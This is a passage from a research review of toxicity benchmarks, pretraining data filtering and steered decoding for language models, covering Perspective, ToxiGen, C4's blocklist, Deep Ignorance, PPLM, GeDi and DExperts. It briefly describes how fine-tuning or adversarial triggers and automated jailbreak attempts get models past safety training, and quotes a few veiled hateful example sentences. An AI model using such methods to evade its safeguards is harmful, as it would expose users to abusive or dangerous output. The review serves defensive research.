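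The changes also affected published rankings. HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models), a leaderboard from Stanford, had been adding models for about six months and kept each model's original scores. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the stored output of all 37 models, the toxic fraction, which is the share of continuations that score as toxic, changed for 13 of them, causing 24 changes in rank. OpenAI's text-curie-001 moved from 35th to 23rd place when its toxic fraction fell from 10.7 to 9.0 percent. Many of the models had such similar scores that the ranking meant little even before the rescoring.

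Research on detoxification had a similar problem, because researchers often copied older methods' scores from earlier papers and ran Perspective only on their own results. Newer versions of Perspective usually gave lower scores, so this favoured the newest method. UDDIA, a method from late 2022, was published with an expected maximum toxicity of 0.33. Within months, the same text scored 0.24, and UDDIA compared less well with the older methods when all the methods were rescored.

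Pozzobon and colleagues advised researchers to publish their models' output with the date it was scored, and to rescore all earlier output before comparing it with new results. After Perspective shuts down, rescoring will require a different classifier.

### One tool for labels, filters and grades

Hartmann and colleagues raise a problem that would exist even if Perspective had never changed. Researchers used Perspective, or benchmarks labelled with it, to grade systems that had been developed using it. They had used it to label training examples for other classifiers and for steering methods, and developers had used it to filter language models' training text.

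Gehman and colleagues used Perspective scores both to select clean text for further training and to measure the improvement. The DeepMind researchers wrote that they filtered with Perspective because it "most closely matches the target in automatic evaluation".

When Perspective is used both to filter training data and to score the model's output, its errors can look like improvements. Suppose Perspective gives harmless sentences in African-American English toxicity scores that are too high. A filter based on those scores removes many such sentences from the training data, and a model trained on the rest writes the dialect less often. Perspective then gives the model a lower toxicity score, even though the model has lost part of the language.

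Hartmann and colleagues base this argument on documented cases and have not measured how far the circularity distorted results. The results were still informative, because human raters in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* also found the detoxified models less toxic on average, although they often disagreed with the classifier about the texts that still scored high. The circularity matters most where the classifier has a consistent bias, because testing more prompts or drawing more samples will not average that bias out.

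### ToxiGen and hate without slurs

Gehman and colleagues warned that their measure relied on rude words and could miss subtler hostility. *ToxiGen* (Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues, 2022) addressed this gap with 274,186 statements about 13 minority groups. Each group has roughly equal numbers of toxic and benign statements, so a classifier cannot do well by treating a group's name as a sign of abuse. About 98 percent of the statements contain no profanity or slurs. One example of veiled hate is the claim that a group was "bred to be good at sports and entertainment".

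GPT-3 wrote the statements. For each group, Hartvigsen and colleagues collected 20 to 50 benign sentences, initially from news articles and blogs, and a similar set of implicitly hateful ones, initially from hate forums and Reddit. They showed GPT-3 several sentences from one set, which led it to write more of the same kind, and added the best results to that set for the next round.

They produced about 14,000 of the statements with an extra step called ALICE, which makes them hard for a classifier. As GPT-3 writes, a search procedure ranks the possible next tokens by a weighted sum:

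score = 0.5 log p(token | text so far) + 0.5 log p(chosen label | text with token)

The first term keeps the sentence fluent, and the second comes from a toxicity classifier. The chosen label is "benign" when the examples are hateful and "toxic" when they are benign, so the search favours hateful sentences that the classifier would pass and harmless sentences that it would flag.

People who checked a sample of ToxiGen judged 94.5 percent of its toxic statements to be hate speech. Training existing classifiers further on ToxiGen improved their performance by 7 to 19 percent on three collections of human-written implicit hate.

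ToxiGen was meant for training and testing classifiers, but researchers also use its statements as prompts. *UniDetox* (Lu, Isonuma and colleagues, 2025) kept the 25 continuations per prompt and both metrics from RealToxicityPrompts, but drew the prompts from ToxiGen and did most of the scoring with the open classifier Detoxify. This only partly solves the original problem, because Detoxify reacts strongly to profanity and may well miss a continuation that is as veiled as its prompt.

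### How developers test current models

Academic researchers still use RealToxicityPrompts, often in a much smaller version. *Projecting Out the Malice* (2026) uses about 1,200 of its most challenging prompts, along with English prompts from PolygloToxicityPrompts, a newer collection in 17 languages. *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026) pairs the original prompts with GPT-2 and Perspective to replicate earlier results. *TriEval* (2026) replaces Perspective with a language model judge because Perspective can change between versions.

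The benchmark still distinguishes between small open models. In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026) gave 1,200 toxic prompts to models with between 1.5 and 14 billion weights and scored the answers with Perspective. The system prompt, a standing instruction to the model, was neutral, encouraged toxic language or prohibited it. Their toxicity probability is the share of all responses that score 0.5 or more, so it is not comparable with a worst-of-25 figure.

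| Model | Neutral instruction | Toxicity encouraged | Toxicity prohibited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 3% | 4% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 13% | 54% | 7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 21% | 67% | 10% |
| s1.1-14B | 45% | 67% | 38% |

The second and fourth models are reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. Kini and colleagues compared each with the ordinary instruction-following model listed above it, and both reasoning models were more toxic under the neutral instruction. Reasoning models were usually more toxic, but a reasoning version of the 7-billion-weight Qwen model produced toxic responses 8 percent of the time, compared with 28 percent for the ordinary version.

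Other tests of open models also find plenty of toxic output. *Cleansing the Artificial Mind* (2026) found that several instruction-following models from the Llama and Qwen families gave toxic responses to between 34 and 40 percent of ToxiGen prompts. *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (2026) reports toxicity probabilities above 98 percent for Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 on toxic prompts, which is too high for the test to distinguish between models. On non-toxic prompts, some instruction-following models stayed below 5 percent.

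The question is harder to answer for the strongest models because their developers mostly report other tests. Stanford's AIMS website lists RealToxicityPrompts as not saturated, meaning that models have not reached the best possible scores, but it bases this on the older models in HELM. According to Kini and colleagues, the technical reports on Qwen3, OpenAI's o1 and Claude Opus 4.6 include no separate evaluation of toxicity. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) organises its safety tests around malicious use and loss of control. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 covers safeguards, user wellbeing, honesty and the model's conduct as an agent, and its safeguard tests include new, harder ones.

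OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the company's earlier standard tests had become "relatively saturated", so it now uses difficult conversations based on real use, chosen because existing models did not handle them well. The main measure is the share of responses that comply with OpenAI's safety policies, and a separate test checks whether the model refuses harmless requests. Developers now mostly measure how an assistant responds to a harmful request, because an assistant can decline, whereas a pretrained model such as GPT-2 could only continue a hostile sentence or change the subject.

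The worst-of-n calculation is still used in tests of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. In one of OpenAI's tests, an automated attacker gets n attempts, and the model fails if it gives unsafe help in any of them. As with the 25 continuations, a model that rarely fails on a single attempt can still be likely to fail the test when n is large.

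## Filtering the training data and retraining on cleaner text

An obvious remedy for toxic web text is to remove it before training. OpenAI used a blocklist of Reddit communities when it built GPT-2's corpus, but about 4.3 percent of the corpus was still toxic by Perspective's scores. OpenWebText, a public replica of that corpus, used no such blocklist, yet Gehman and colleagues found that only 2.1 percent of it was toxic. This doesn't show that the blocklist had no effect, because the two corpora cover different periods and share only about 29 percent of their documents.

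OpenWebText keeps the web address of each page, so Gehman and colleagues could trace where its text came from. Reddit users had shared at least 212,000 of its documents, or 3 percent, in communities that Reddit banned or quarantined, and these documents were more toxic than the others. News sites with a poor record for accuracy also had a higher proportion of toxic articles, but the correlation between accuracy and toxicity was modest (−0.35). A list of bad sources would therefore miss much of the abuse, and developers turned to rules that inspect the text itself.

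### Blocklists and the C4 corpus

The best-documented blocklist is the one used to filter C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, which Google researchers made from a single snapshot of Common Crawl and used to train the model T5. They dropped every page that contained any word on the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words". Its creators wrote it to keep such words out of a search engine's autocomplete suggestions, where wrongly hiding a suggestion does little harm.

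*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) rebuilt C4 with and without the blocklist. The blocklist removed 8 percent of the documents (from 395 million to 365 million) but 21 percent of the tokens (from 198 billion to 156 billion). The removed documents averaged about 1,400 tokens, more than three times the average for those that stayed. This is to be expected, since a single listed word can remove a document and longer documents are more likely to contain one.

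Dodge and colleagues then sorted 100,000 of the removed pages into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Only 16 clusters, with 31 percent of the pages, were largely sexual. Others dealt with medicine, science, law and politics. To see which groups the list affected most, they calculated the pointwise mutual information between mentioning an identity and being removed:

PMI = log [ p(mention and removal) / ( p(mention) × p(removal) ) ]

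This measure is zero when the two are unrelated and rises as they occur together more often. Words for sexual orientations had the highest values, above those for races and ethnicities. When the researchers read a sample of 50 removed pages that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay", they judged 22 percent of the "lesbian" pages and 36 percent of the "gay" pages to be inoffensive or non-sexual. Several of those pages were about same-sex marriage or dating.

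They also estimated each page's dialect, using a statistical model that other researchers had fitted to 60 million tweets and US census data. The blocklist removed 42 percent of pages in African-American English and 32 percent in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2 percent in White-aligned English. This is partly because the list includes reclaimed slurs, which are less offensive when members of the targeted group use them. A dialect model built on tweets may misclassify web pages, but it would have to be very wrong to produce a gap this large.

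After filtering, African-American English made up 0.07 percent of C4's pages. Based on the removal rate, its share before filtering was only about 0.11 percent, so the blocklist worsened an existing shortage. Dodge and colleagues advise against using blocklists on web corpora, partly because hateful text often contains no listed word.

### Scoring a page by what might follow it

Ngo, Raterink and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration*, tried to filter by viewpoint instead of vocabulary. At the AI company Cohere, they trained a model with 1.5 billion weights on 366 gigabytes of web text and wrote four "trigger phrases" that expressed views they wanted to remove, such as "Black people are inferior to white people." They appended each phrase to the opening of each document and had the model calculate how probable the phrase was as a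 continuation. For a phrase t made of tokens t₁, t₂ and so on, and a document d,

log p(t | d) = Σₖ log p(tₖ | d, t₁, …, tₖ₋₁)

The racist phrase is more probable after a racist tract than after a recipe. Ngo and colleagues removed a document if its highest score over the four phrases was above −4.0. The threshold is presumably an average per token, since a total of −4 would mean the model gave the whole sentence a 1.8 percent chance of coming next, which is implausibly high for any particular sentence.

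They first applied a blocklist, and the likelihood filter then removed another 3.7 percent of the data. Models with 355 million weights, trained from scratch on each version, gave these results:

| Training data | Maximum toxicity | Accuracy at predicting a passage's last word |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 0.93 | 68.0% |
| Blocklist only | 0.88 | 62.2% |
| Blocklist and likelihood filter | 0.78 | 67.5% |

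The filter reduced toxicity more than the blocklist had, and Perspective would have missed most of the pages it removed. But the filter was very imprecise. Eleven of the company's staff read samples and judged 9.4 percent of the documents marked for removal to be harmful, compared with 0.7 percent of the rest. Of the marked documents, another 5.9 percent discussed or opposed hateful views, and 83 percent were harmless. One discarded page contained a newspaper's rules asking readers to keep their comments civil.

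It is hard to see why removing still more text restored nearly all the accuracy lost with the blocklist. Ngo and colleagues took it as a sign of a better corpus, but variation between training runs could also have contributed. They also suggested that filtered models do worse on standard tests partly because the tests contain offensive text. Their follow-up counts against this, because when they removed the sentences with blocklisted words from one test, the filtered model's perplexity was still 10 percent worse than the unfiltered model's, the same gap as before.

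The method also needs a fairly large model already trained on the unfiltered text, because smaller ones did not reliably find relevant pages. Phrases about politics worked better than phrases about sexism or homophobia, perhaps because news dominated the corpus. Ngo and colleagues warned that a government or movement could use the same procedure to remove its opponents' views.

### Further training on clean text

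Retraining from scratch was expensive, so Ngo and colleagues also continued training the blocklist model on the likelihood-filtered data. Its maximum toxicity fell to 0.80, almost as low as with retraining, but its accuracy did not recover.

Gehman and colleagues had tested this lower-compute approach, called domain-adaptive pretraining (DAPT), on the small version of GPT-2 a year earlier. They ranked OpenWebText's documents by toxicity, took about 150,000 from the least toxic 2 percent, and ran three more passes of ordinary next-token training on them. For comparison, they did the same with the most toxic documents.

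Keskar and colleagues had trained CTRL with a reserved token in front of every document to identify its source. Gehman and colleagues also tried a similar method, with tokens that labelled documents as toxic or non-toxic. They trained GPT-2 on a random sample of documents labelled this way and put the non-toxic token in front of each test prompt.

| Version of GPT-2 | Toxicity probability, no prompt | Non-toxic prompts | Toxic prompts | Perplexity on web text |
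|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.33 | 0.48 | 0.88 | 18.0 |
| DAPT on clean text | 0.09 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 18.6 |
| Control token | 0.26 | 0.44 | 0.84 | 18.9 |
| DAPT on toxic text | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.96 | 18.5 |

Domain-adaptive pretraining (DAPT) on clean text halved the toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts and barely raised perplexity. The model trained on abusive text had almost the same perplexity as the one trained on clean text.

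The control token probably did so little because the random sample contained few toxic documents. At OpenWebText's rate of 2.1 percent, only about 3,200 of the 150,000 would have carried the toxic label. Nearly all the others carried the non-toxic label, so the model could learn little from that label except that a document was an ordinary web page. Later researchers added labels during pretraining, when a model processes far more text. In 2023 Korbak and colleagues trained models on text labelled with scores for human preferences. *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) reports that these models, which had roughly 100 million weights, were less toxic than models that had only been fine-tuned.

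### Why a model does not simply forget

After domain-adaptive pretraining (DAPT) on clean text, GPT-2 still produced something toxic for 59 percent of toxic prompts. Gehman and colleagues suggested that the model may have memorised toxic passages, or that such passages affect it more strongly than ordinary text and are harder to unlearn.

A simpler explanation is that next-token training changes a model's predictions for the contexts that appear in the training text. Clean documents contain few toxic passages, so further training on them gives the model almost no direct correction about how to continue one. Any improvement on toxic prompts has to carry over from other contexts. The results fit this explanation. Assuming all continuations in each setting were equally likely to be toxic, DAPT cut the chance of a toxic one by a factor of about four without a prompt, but by little more than two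 after a toxic prompt. The clean set was also small, with about 2 percent as many documents as GPT-2's original corpus.

Later methods of fine-tuning have the same weakness. Maini and colleagues trained several models to refuse harmful requests until almost none complied. They then fine-tuned the models on school mathematics problems, which have nothing to do with safety, and a model pretrained on ordinary web text again complied with 38.8 percent of harmful requests. Evidently, the model could still produce the behaviour it had been trained to refuse. This is the main argument for addressing the problem in pretraining, but it doesn't show whether removing toxic text is the best way to do so.

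### Classifier thresholds and the ability to recognise abuse

Unlike a blocklist, a classifier lets developers choose the score above which to discard a document. DeepMind trained models at three thresholds in 2021. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) used models with 1.5 billion weights to test five thresholds, C4's blocklist, and an "inverse" filter that discards the least toxic pages. They measured how much toxic text each model produced, how well it identified toxic text, and how well it answered questions on unrelated subjects. They fine-tuned every model on examples of each task before the last two tests.

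The table gives results for C4 as percentage changes from a model trained on the corpus without any toxicity filter.

| Documents removed | Text kept | Toxic output | Recognising toxicity | Answering questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective score below 0.06 (inverse filter) | 92% | +15.6 | +1.4 | +1.7 |
| Above 0.95 | 98% | 0.0 | −0.7 | +0.2 |
| Above 0.9 | 95% | −9.0 | −0.9 | −0.7 |
| Above 0.7 | 86% | −23.8 | −1.6 | −1.2 |
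| Above 0.5 | 76% | −35.0 | −1.8 | −2.0 |
| Above 0.3 | 61% | −52.1 | −5.2 | −2.7 |
| Any blocklisted word | 79% | −25.6 | −1.8 | not reported |

Toxic output fell steadily as the filtering threshold became stricter. On C4, the classifier achieved about the same reduction as the blocklist while removing 14 percent of the text instead of 21 percent. That advantage may be inflated, because Perspective both filtered the data and graded the output. On a second corpus, the Pile, the two methods were about equally efficient.

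Filtering also made the models worse at recognising abuse. The loss was small at moderate thresholds and became serious only at the strictest one, where accuracy on the hardest of the four detection tests fell from 84.2 to 75.6 percent. The models had all been fine-tuned on labelled examples of abuse before the tests, so a few thousand examples evidently did not make up for what pretraining had left out. Longpre and colleagues advise developers who want to build a content moderator on top of a language model to use the inverse filter.

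The loss in question answering is harder to interpret. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that the filtered models may have done worse simply because they had less text to learn from. But the inverse filter also removed 8 percent of the text, and the model trained on the remaining text improved, so quantity can't be the whole explanation. Toxic pages may tend to be useful in other ways. In both corpora, documents with high toxicity scores were longer and better written by the usual measures, and books were the most toxic category but among the highest in quality.

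Because of this overlap, filters that keep only "high-quality" pages, meaning those that resemble Wikipedia or published books, raised toxic output by 7 to 11 percent, even as they improved performance on most tasks. Longpre and colleagues listed 17 well-known models released up to early 2023. The developers of all 17 had filtered for quality, but only four had filtered for toxicity.

### Adding toxic text on purpose

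In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) extended the case against filtering. They argued that few people still use a purely pretrained model, so developers should choose the training data that produces the least toxic model after all later steps. A model might be easier to correct if it has a clear internal representation of toxicity.

Their reasoning starts from how a network stores concepts. Each concept corresponds roughly to a direction in the space of the network's internal activations, and because there are more concepts than dimensions, the directions have to overlap. Li and colleagues define the entanglement of concept i as its largest overlap with any other concept:

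Eᵢ = max over j ≠ i of | vᵢ · vⱼ |

Here each v is a direction of length 1, so the value runs from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (complete overlap). In a toy network with four dimensions and twelve features, features that were rare in the training data had the highest entanglement, and adding more examples of them reduced it. If toxicity is rare in the training text, pushing the network away from its toxicity direction would also disturb unrelated concepts.

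To test this on language, they trained models with 1 billion weights on a fixed amount of text from C4 plus varying amounts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. The 4chan share ranged from 0 to 25 percent, and they trained two models on each mixture. They then tried several ways of making the models less toxic. One was steering, which shifts the activations away from the toxicity direction as the model generates text. Another was direct preference optimisation (DPO), a simpler relative of RLHF that trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Toxicity is Perspective's score from 0 to 100, and the last column is the cross-entropy loss on ordinary web text.

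| Pretraining data and treatment | ToxiGen prompts | RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, no treatment | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| 10% 4chan, no treatment | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| Clean, medium steering | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 |
| 10% 4chan, weak steering | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| Clean, strong steering | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% 4chan, strong steering | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |
| Clean, DPO | 38.9 | 29.7 | 2.71 |
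| 10% 4chan, DPO | 27.5 | 13.0 | 2.73 |

The 4chan model started out more toxic than the clean model and ended up less toxic under every treatment. Strong steering gave the most striking results, but it is a poor basis for comparison because it raised the loss to 3.23, which corresponds to a perplexity of 25, up from 14 for the untreated model. It is fairer to compare weak steering of the 4chan model with medium steering of the clean one. In that comparison, the 4chan model matched the clean model on RealToxicityPrompts and did much better on ToxiGen, with less damage to its English. The DPO results are more relevant to today's assistants, and they show a large benefit at almost the same loss.

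Toxicity after steering was lowest when about 10 percent of the training data came from 4chan, and it rose again above that share. Li and colleagues say that developers should find the right amount by experiment, which is sensible because the models tested were small. 4chan also has a distinctive style, so it may be easier for a network to separate from other text than the scattered abuse in an ordinary web crawl. Publishing the weights of such a model also gives users a more toxic starting point if those users skip the later detoxification.

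### Rewriting harmful pages

Maini and colleagues tried to remove the harm from harmful web pages while keeping the information. Classifiers scored web text from 0 (safe) to 5. A separate language model rewrote the moderately harmful pages with explanations and warnings, and turned the worst ones into dialogues in which someone refuses a harmful request. It then rewrote those dialogues as short moral lessons. The researchers trained models with 1.7 billion weights on different versions of the text.

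They measured the share of harmful requests that each model complied with after refusal training and the further training on mathematics.

| Pretraining text | Harmful requests complied with |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest pages | 43.8% |
| Safest pages and rewritten pages | 33.6% |
| The same, with refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, with moral lessons | 20.0% |
| The same, with harm labels and a search that avoids them | 8.4% |

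Filtering alone made the model slightly worse. Maini and colleagues think that a model trained only on safe pages has no basis for learning how to respond to unsafe ones, which agrees with what Longpre and colleagues found about recognition. But Maini and colleagues measured whether the model complied with requests such as one for malware, while the earlier work measured whether it produced insults, which the same filter had reduced.

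The last row uses a stronger form of the control token. During pretraining, the researchers inserted a special marker at 5 percent of the positions in harmful passages. When the finished model writes, a search procedure keeps several candidate continuations and discards the half most likely to be followed by the marker. When the researchers introduced the marker only in fine-tuning, the model complied with about 30 percent of harmful requests.

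Rewriting has its own drawbacks. One published example turns a museum-style caption for a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, into a conversation between a parent and a child that opens without mentioning the city or the year. The caption was a factual record of an atrocity, and a filter that treats it as harmful text repeats the mistake of C4's blocklist, which removed medical and legal pages.

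### Removing dangerous knowledge

Filtering has had more success with a different target, knowledge that could help someone make biological weapons. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) wanted to release a model's weights publicly without giving users that knowledge. Anyone who has the weights can fine-tune the model to stop refusing requests, usually within a few hundred training steps, so they tried to keep the model from learning the knowledge in the first place.

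"Deep Ignorance" used a language model to extract technical terms from about 24,000 biology papers, then flagged every training document that contained at least two of them, which was 8.42 percent of the documents. A classifier could then review the flagged documents and return the harmless ones, using less than 1 percent of the computation needed for training. The strictest version skipped this review and discarded every flagged document. The models had 6.9 billion weights and were trained on 550 billion tokens. They were tested with questions about virology and related subjects, as a proxy for knowledge that is actually dangerous.

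The filtered models did much worse on these questions, at about the level of chance in one version of the test, and no worse on unrelated subjects. O'Brien and colleagues also tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models for 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens of the relevant biology. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models protected by earlier methods. But when the researchers put a passage containing the answer in the prompt, the filtered models readily used it. Adding a method that scrambles the model's processing of such material prevented this, but it stopped working when the researchers combined the passage with fine-tuning.

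A crude word list succeeded here after doing so badly on C4, probably because it is easier to keep a model from learning specific facts than from learning to be rude. A model can't state the result of a virology experiment that it has never encountered and can't work out, but it can assemble an insult from everyday words, and nearly any large collection of human writing shows how. It also matters less that the model can't recognise the filtered material when the aim is to keep it ignorant of that material.

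Companies still filter for offensive content, but usually as one step among several. Cohere's report on *Command A* (2025) describes removing websites known for sexual content or child abuse material, then running a classifier for low-quality and sexual pages. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes automatically filtering out sexual and other unsuitable content before separate safety training, with filters for individual harms planned for later. O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading developers had mentioned filtering harmful text from their pretraining data, but none had published precise details of what or how much they removed, or how they checked that the filter worked.

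## Steering the model while it writes

Unlike filtering and retraining, steered decoding leaves the weights alone and changes the next-token probabilities during generation. A user can therefore adjust its strength for each task or switch it off, for instance to write a crime novel with realistic threats. Most of the methods approximate one formula:

p(x | a) ∝ p(x) · p(a | x)

Here x is a text and a is an attribute such as "not toxic". The language model supplies p(x), its probability of writing the text. A second, usually much smaller model supplies p(a | x), the probability that the text has the attribute. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", since the products still need rescaling to add up to 1. Suppose the language model gives one sentence a probability of 0.02 and another 0.01, while a classifier gives them a 10 percent and a 90 percent chance of not being toxic. The products are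 0.002 and 0.009, so the second sentence goes from half as likely as the first to 4.5 times as likely. RLHF aims at a similar product, with a reward in place of the classifier.

The formula applies to whole texts, but a language model chooses one token at a time from a vocabulary of about 50,000. At each step, the program would need to estimate how likely every candidate token is to lead to toxic text, but most toxicity classifiers were trained on finished comments rather than unfinished sentences.

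### Word filters and vocabulary shifting

The crudest method sets p(a | x) to 0 for any text that contains a banned word and to 1 for all other text. Gehman and colleagues tried this on GPT-2 with the same list of "dirty" words that Google had used to clean C4. Many words consist of several tokens, so the filter blocked whichever token would have completed a listed word. The toxicity probability fell only from 0.48 to 0.43 on non-toxic prompts and from 0.88 to 0.81 on toxic ones.

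*Self-Diagnosis and Self-Debiasing* (Schick, Udupa and Schütze, 2021) explains why such filters achieve so little. A model can easily write something hateful using words that are harmless on their own and too useful to ban. The list of banned terms also blocks innocent text, since it includes "sex", "nudity" and the phrases "tied up" and "make me some".

Vocabulary shifting is a softer version of the same idea. Gehman and colleagues gave every token two adjustable numbers, one for its association with toxic text and one for non-toxic text. They froze GPT-2, ran it on documents labeled toxic or non-toxic, and trained only these numbers to improve its predictions. During generation, the program multiplies each token's non-toxic number by a strength β, which they set to 3, and adds the result to the token's logit.

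This worked somewhat better than the filter, with toxicity probabilities of 0.39 and 0.80. Perplexity on web text rose from 18.0 to 19.0. The main weakness is that a token gets the same shift in every context, so "trash" loses as much probability after "please take out the" as after "those people are".

### Rejecting finished text

A classifier can judge a text properly once it is complete, so another option is to let the model finish writing, score the text, and try again if the score is bad. This method follows the formula most closely, because if the program keeps each text with probability p(a | x) and discards it otherwise, the texts it keeps are distributed exactly in proportion to p(x) · p(a | x).

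The drawback is the extra computation. The average number of attempts is 1 divided by the share of texts that pass. When 2.6 percent of continuations are toxic, as with GPT-2 on ordinary prompts, filtering with a perfect classifier would take an average of 1.03 attempts per text. For a prompt that leads to abuse 95 percent of the time, it would take 20. Schick and colleagues reject the approach because it offers no real solution when a model constantly produces biased text.

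A common variant generates a fixed number of texts and keeps the one with the best score. Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues tested it on GPT-2 with human raters in *Plug and Play Language Models* (2019). Choosing the best of several texts raised the success rate from 19.3 to 41.5 percent when the target was a positive or negative tone, but only from 11.1 to 15.8 percent when it was a topic such as religion or computers. GPT-2 seldom wrote about the target topic by chance, so there was often no suitable text to choose.

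### PPLM: following the classifier's gradient

Dathathri and colleagues' method, the plug and play language model (PPLM), influences the text while the model is still writing it by changing the model's memory of what it has written so far. As a transformer reads a text, each layer stores a key and a value for every token, both of which are lists of numbers. The key affects how strongly later tokens attend to that token, and the value holds the information they take from it. All information about earlier text reaches later tokens through this cache of keys and values.

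For each new token, PPLM goes through the following steps:

1. The model reads the text so far and calculates its next-token probabilities as usual.
2. A small classifier estimates p(a | x) from the model's internal representation of the text and a provisional next token. No single token exists yet, so PPLM uses an average of all the candidates, weighted by their probabilities.
3. The program calculates the gradient of log p(a | x) with respect to the cached keys and values. For each number in the cache, this gives the effect of a slight increase on the classifier's estimate.
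4. It shifts the cache a small step in the direction that raises the estimate, and repeats the calculation, usually 3 to 10 times.
5. The model recalculates the next-token probabilities from the altered cache, and the program draws a token from them.

If H is the original cache and ΔH is the total change so far, which starts at zero, each step is

ΔH ← ΔH + α · g / ‖g‖^γ, where g = ∇ log p(a | H + ΔH)

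The step size is α. Dividing the gradient by a power of its length, ‖g‖, keeps very large or very small gradients from distorting the steps.

Left unchecked, this procedure would soon find nonsense that happens to please the classifier. PPLM has two safeguards against this. One is a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the altered next-token distribution has moved from the original, which the program includes in the gradient with a small weight, typically 0.01. The other is to combine the altered distribution p̃ with the original p:

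p_final ∝ p̃^m · p^(1−m)

Dathathri and colleagues found that values of m from 0.8 to 0.95 worked well. With m at 0.9, a token with a probability of 0.3 under the altered model and 0.0001 under the original drops to about 0.13 before rescaling. The original model thus still lowers the probability of words that make no sense.

Changing the cache to steer GPT-2 towards a list of scientific words also led it to write related words that were not on the list. PPLM raised the share of texts on the requested topic from 11.1 to 46.9 percent without choosing among several texts. Its classifiers had only about a thousand weights per attribute, and the language model needed no further training.

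To reduce toxicity, Dathathri and colleagues trained a classifier on comments from one of Jigsaw's public competitions and used it to move the cache away from the "toxic" label. They first tried this against adversarial triggers, strings of near-gibberish that other researchers had optimised to make GPT-2 produce racist text. The share of passages that were toxic fell from 63.6 to 4.6 percent. The results were less clear when the prompt was just the name of an ethnic group. Out of 50 passages for each prompt, the number of toxic ones fell from 5 to 3 for "Asians" and from 6 to 2 for "Jews", but rose from 4 to 5 for "Blacks". These samples are too small for a difference of one or two passages to mean much.

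PPLM was also slow, because it makes several forward and backward passes through the network for each token. Gehman and colleagues measured 14 seconds per continuation of up to 20 tokens, compared with 0.2 seconds for plain GPT-2. At that speed, generating 25 continuations for each of their prompts, one at a time, would have taken more than a year.

### GeDi: a classifier made from a language model

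An ordinary classifier could steer generation without gradients by scoring every candidate token in context, but it would have to run about 50,000 times for each token of output. *GeDi* (Krause, Gotmare and colleagues, 2020), short for "generative discriminator", avoids this by using a second language model as the classifier.

The researchers, at the software company Salesforce, fine-tuned a GPT-2 with 345 million weights on comments that began with a label, either toxic or non-toxic. This is the control-token method of CTRL, but GeDi doesn't use the labelled model to write. Instead, the program runs it twice on the text so far, once with each label. Each run gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary at once, so two runs are enough to classify all the candidates. By Bayes' rule, if both labels are equally likely beforehand,

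p(non-toxic | x) = p(x | non-toxic) / [ p(x | non-toxic) + p(x | toxic) ]

where x is the text including the candidate token. The program then uses this class probability to adjust the main model:

p_new(token) ∝ p(token) · p(non-toxic | x)^ω

When the weight ω is 1, this is the formula from the start of the section, applied to one token. Higher values strengthen the effect. Krause and colleagues used 30, probably in part because they averaged the evidence over the length of the text, which leaves each new word with little influence. They also removed many of the candidates with the lowest class probabilities, and in their experiments the program always chose the most likely remaining token.

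Comparing two labels also helps keep the subject of the guide's training data out of the text. A model fine-tuned on film reviews tends to turn everything it writes into a film review, so it gives "cinematic" a high probability whatever the label. Because the probability is high for both labels, it cancels out, and only the difference between the labels affects the main model. In their tests, Krause and colleagues could therefore use a guide trained on film reviews to control the tone of passages that still read like a novel.

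With the detoxifying guide, the model sometimes stopped in the middle of a sentence. Unfinished text could still turn toxic, so the guide rated a text as very likely harmless only once it had ended, and this probably favoured the token that ends the text. Krause and colleagues fixed the problem by setting the guide's initial estimate to treat the text as probably harmless.

Human raters scored 100 texts from each model for toxicity, from 1 to 3, and for linguistic quality, from 1 to 4. GeDi lowered the average toxicity of the largest GPT-2 from 1.45 to 1.17 and raised its quality slightly, from 3.23 to 3.44. GeDi took 0.095 seconds per token, compared with 0.060 for the unguided model and 3.1 for PPLM. However, the effect on quality was worse for African-American English than for other kinds of English.

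Kevin Yang and Dan Klein dealt with unfinished text more directly in FUDGE (2021). They trained a classifier on the beginnings of texts to predict whether the whole text would have the attribute, then multiplied its prediction by the language model's probability, following the formula.

### DExperts: adding one model and subtracting another

*DEXPERTS* (Liu, Sap and colleagues, 2021) used two fine-tuned copies of GPT-2 instead of a class probability. The "expert" was trained on non-toxic comments and the "anti-expert" on toxic ones, all from Jigsaw's Civil Comments data. A comment counted as toxic if at least half its raters called it toxic, and as non-toxic if none did. This gave about 160,000 toxic comments and 1.4 million non-toxic ones.

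At each step, all three models read the same text. If z, z⁺ and z⁻ are the logits of the base model, the expert and the anti-expert, the new probabilities are

p_new = softmax( z + α (z⁺ − z⁻) )

Adding logits has the same effect as multiplying probabilities, so this is equivalent to

p_new(token) ∝ p(token) · [ p⁺(token) / p⁻(token) ]^α

Liu and colleagues set α to 2. They applied nucleus sampling to the base model before combining the models, so the experts could only affect the choice among tokens that were already plausible under the base model.

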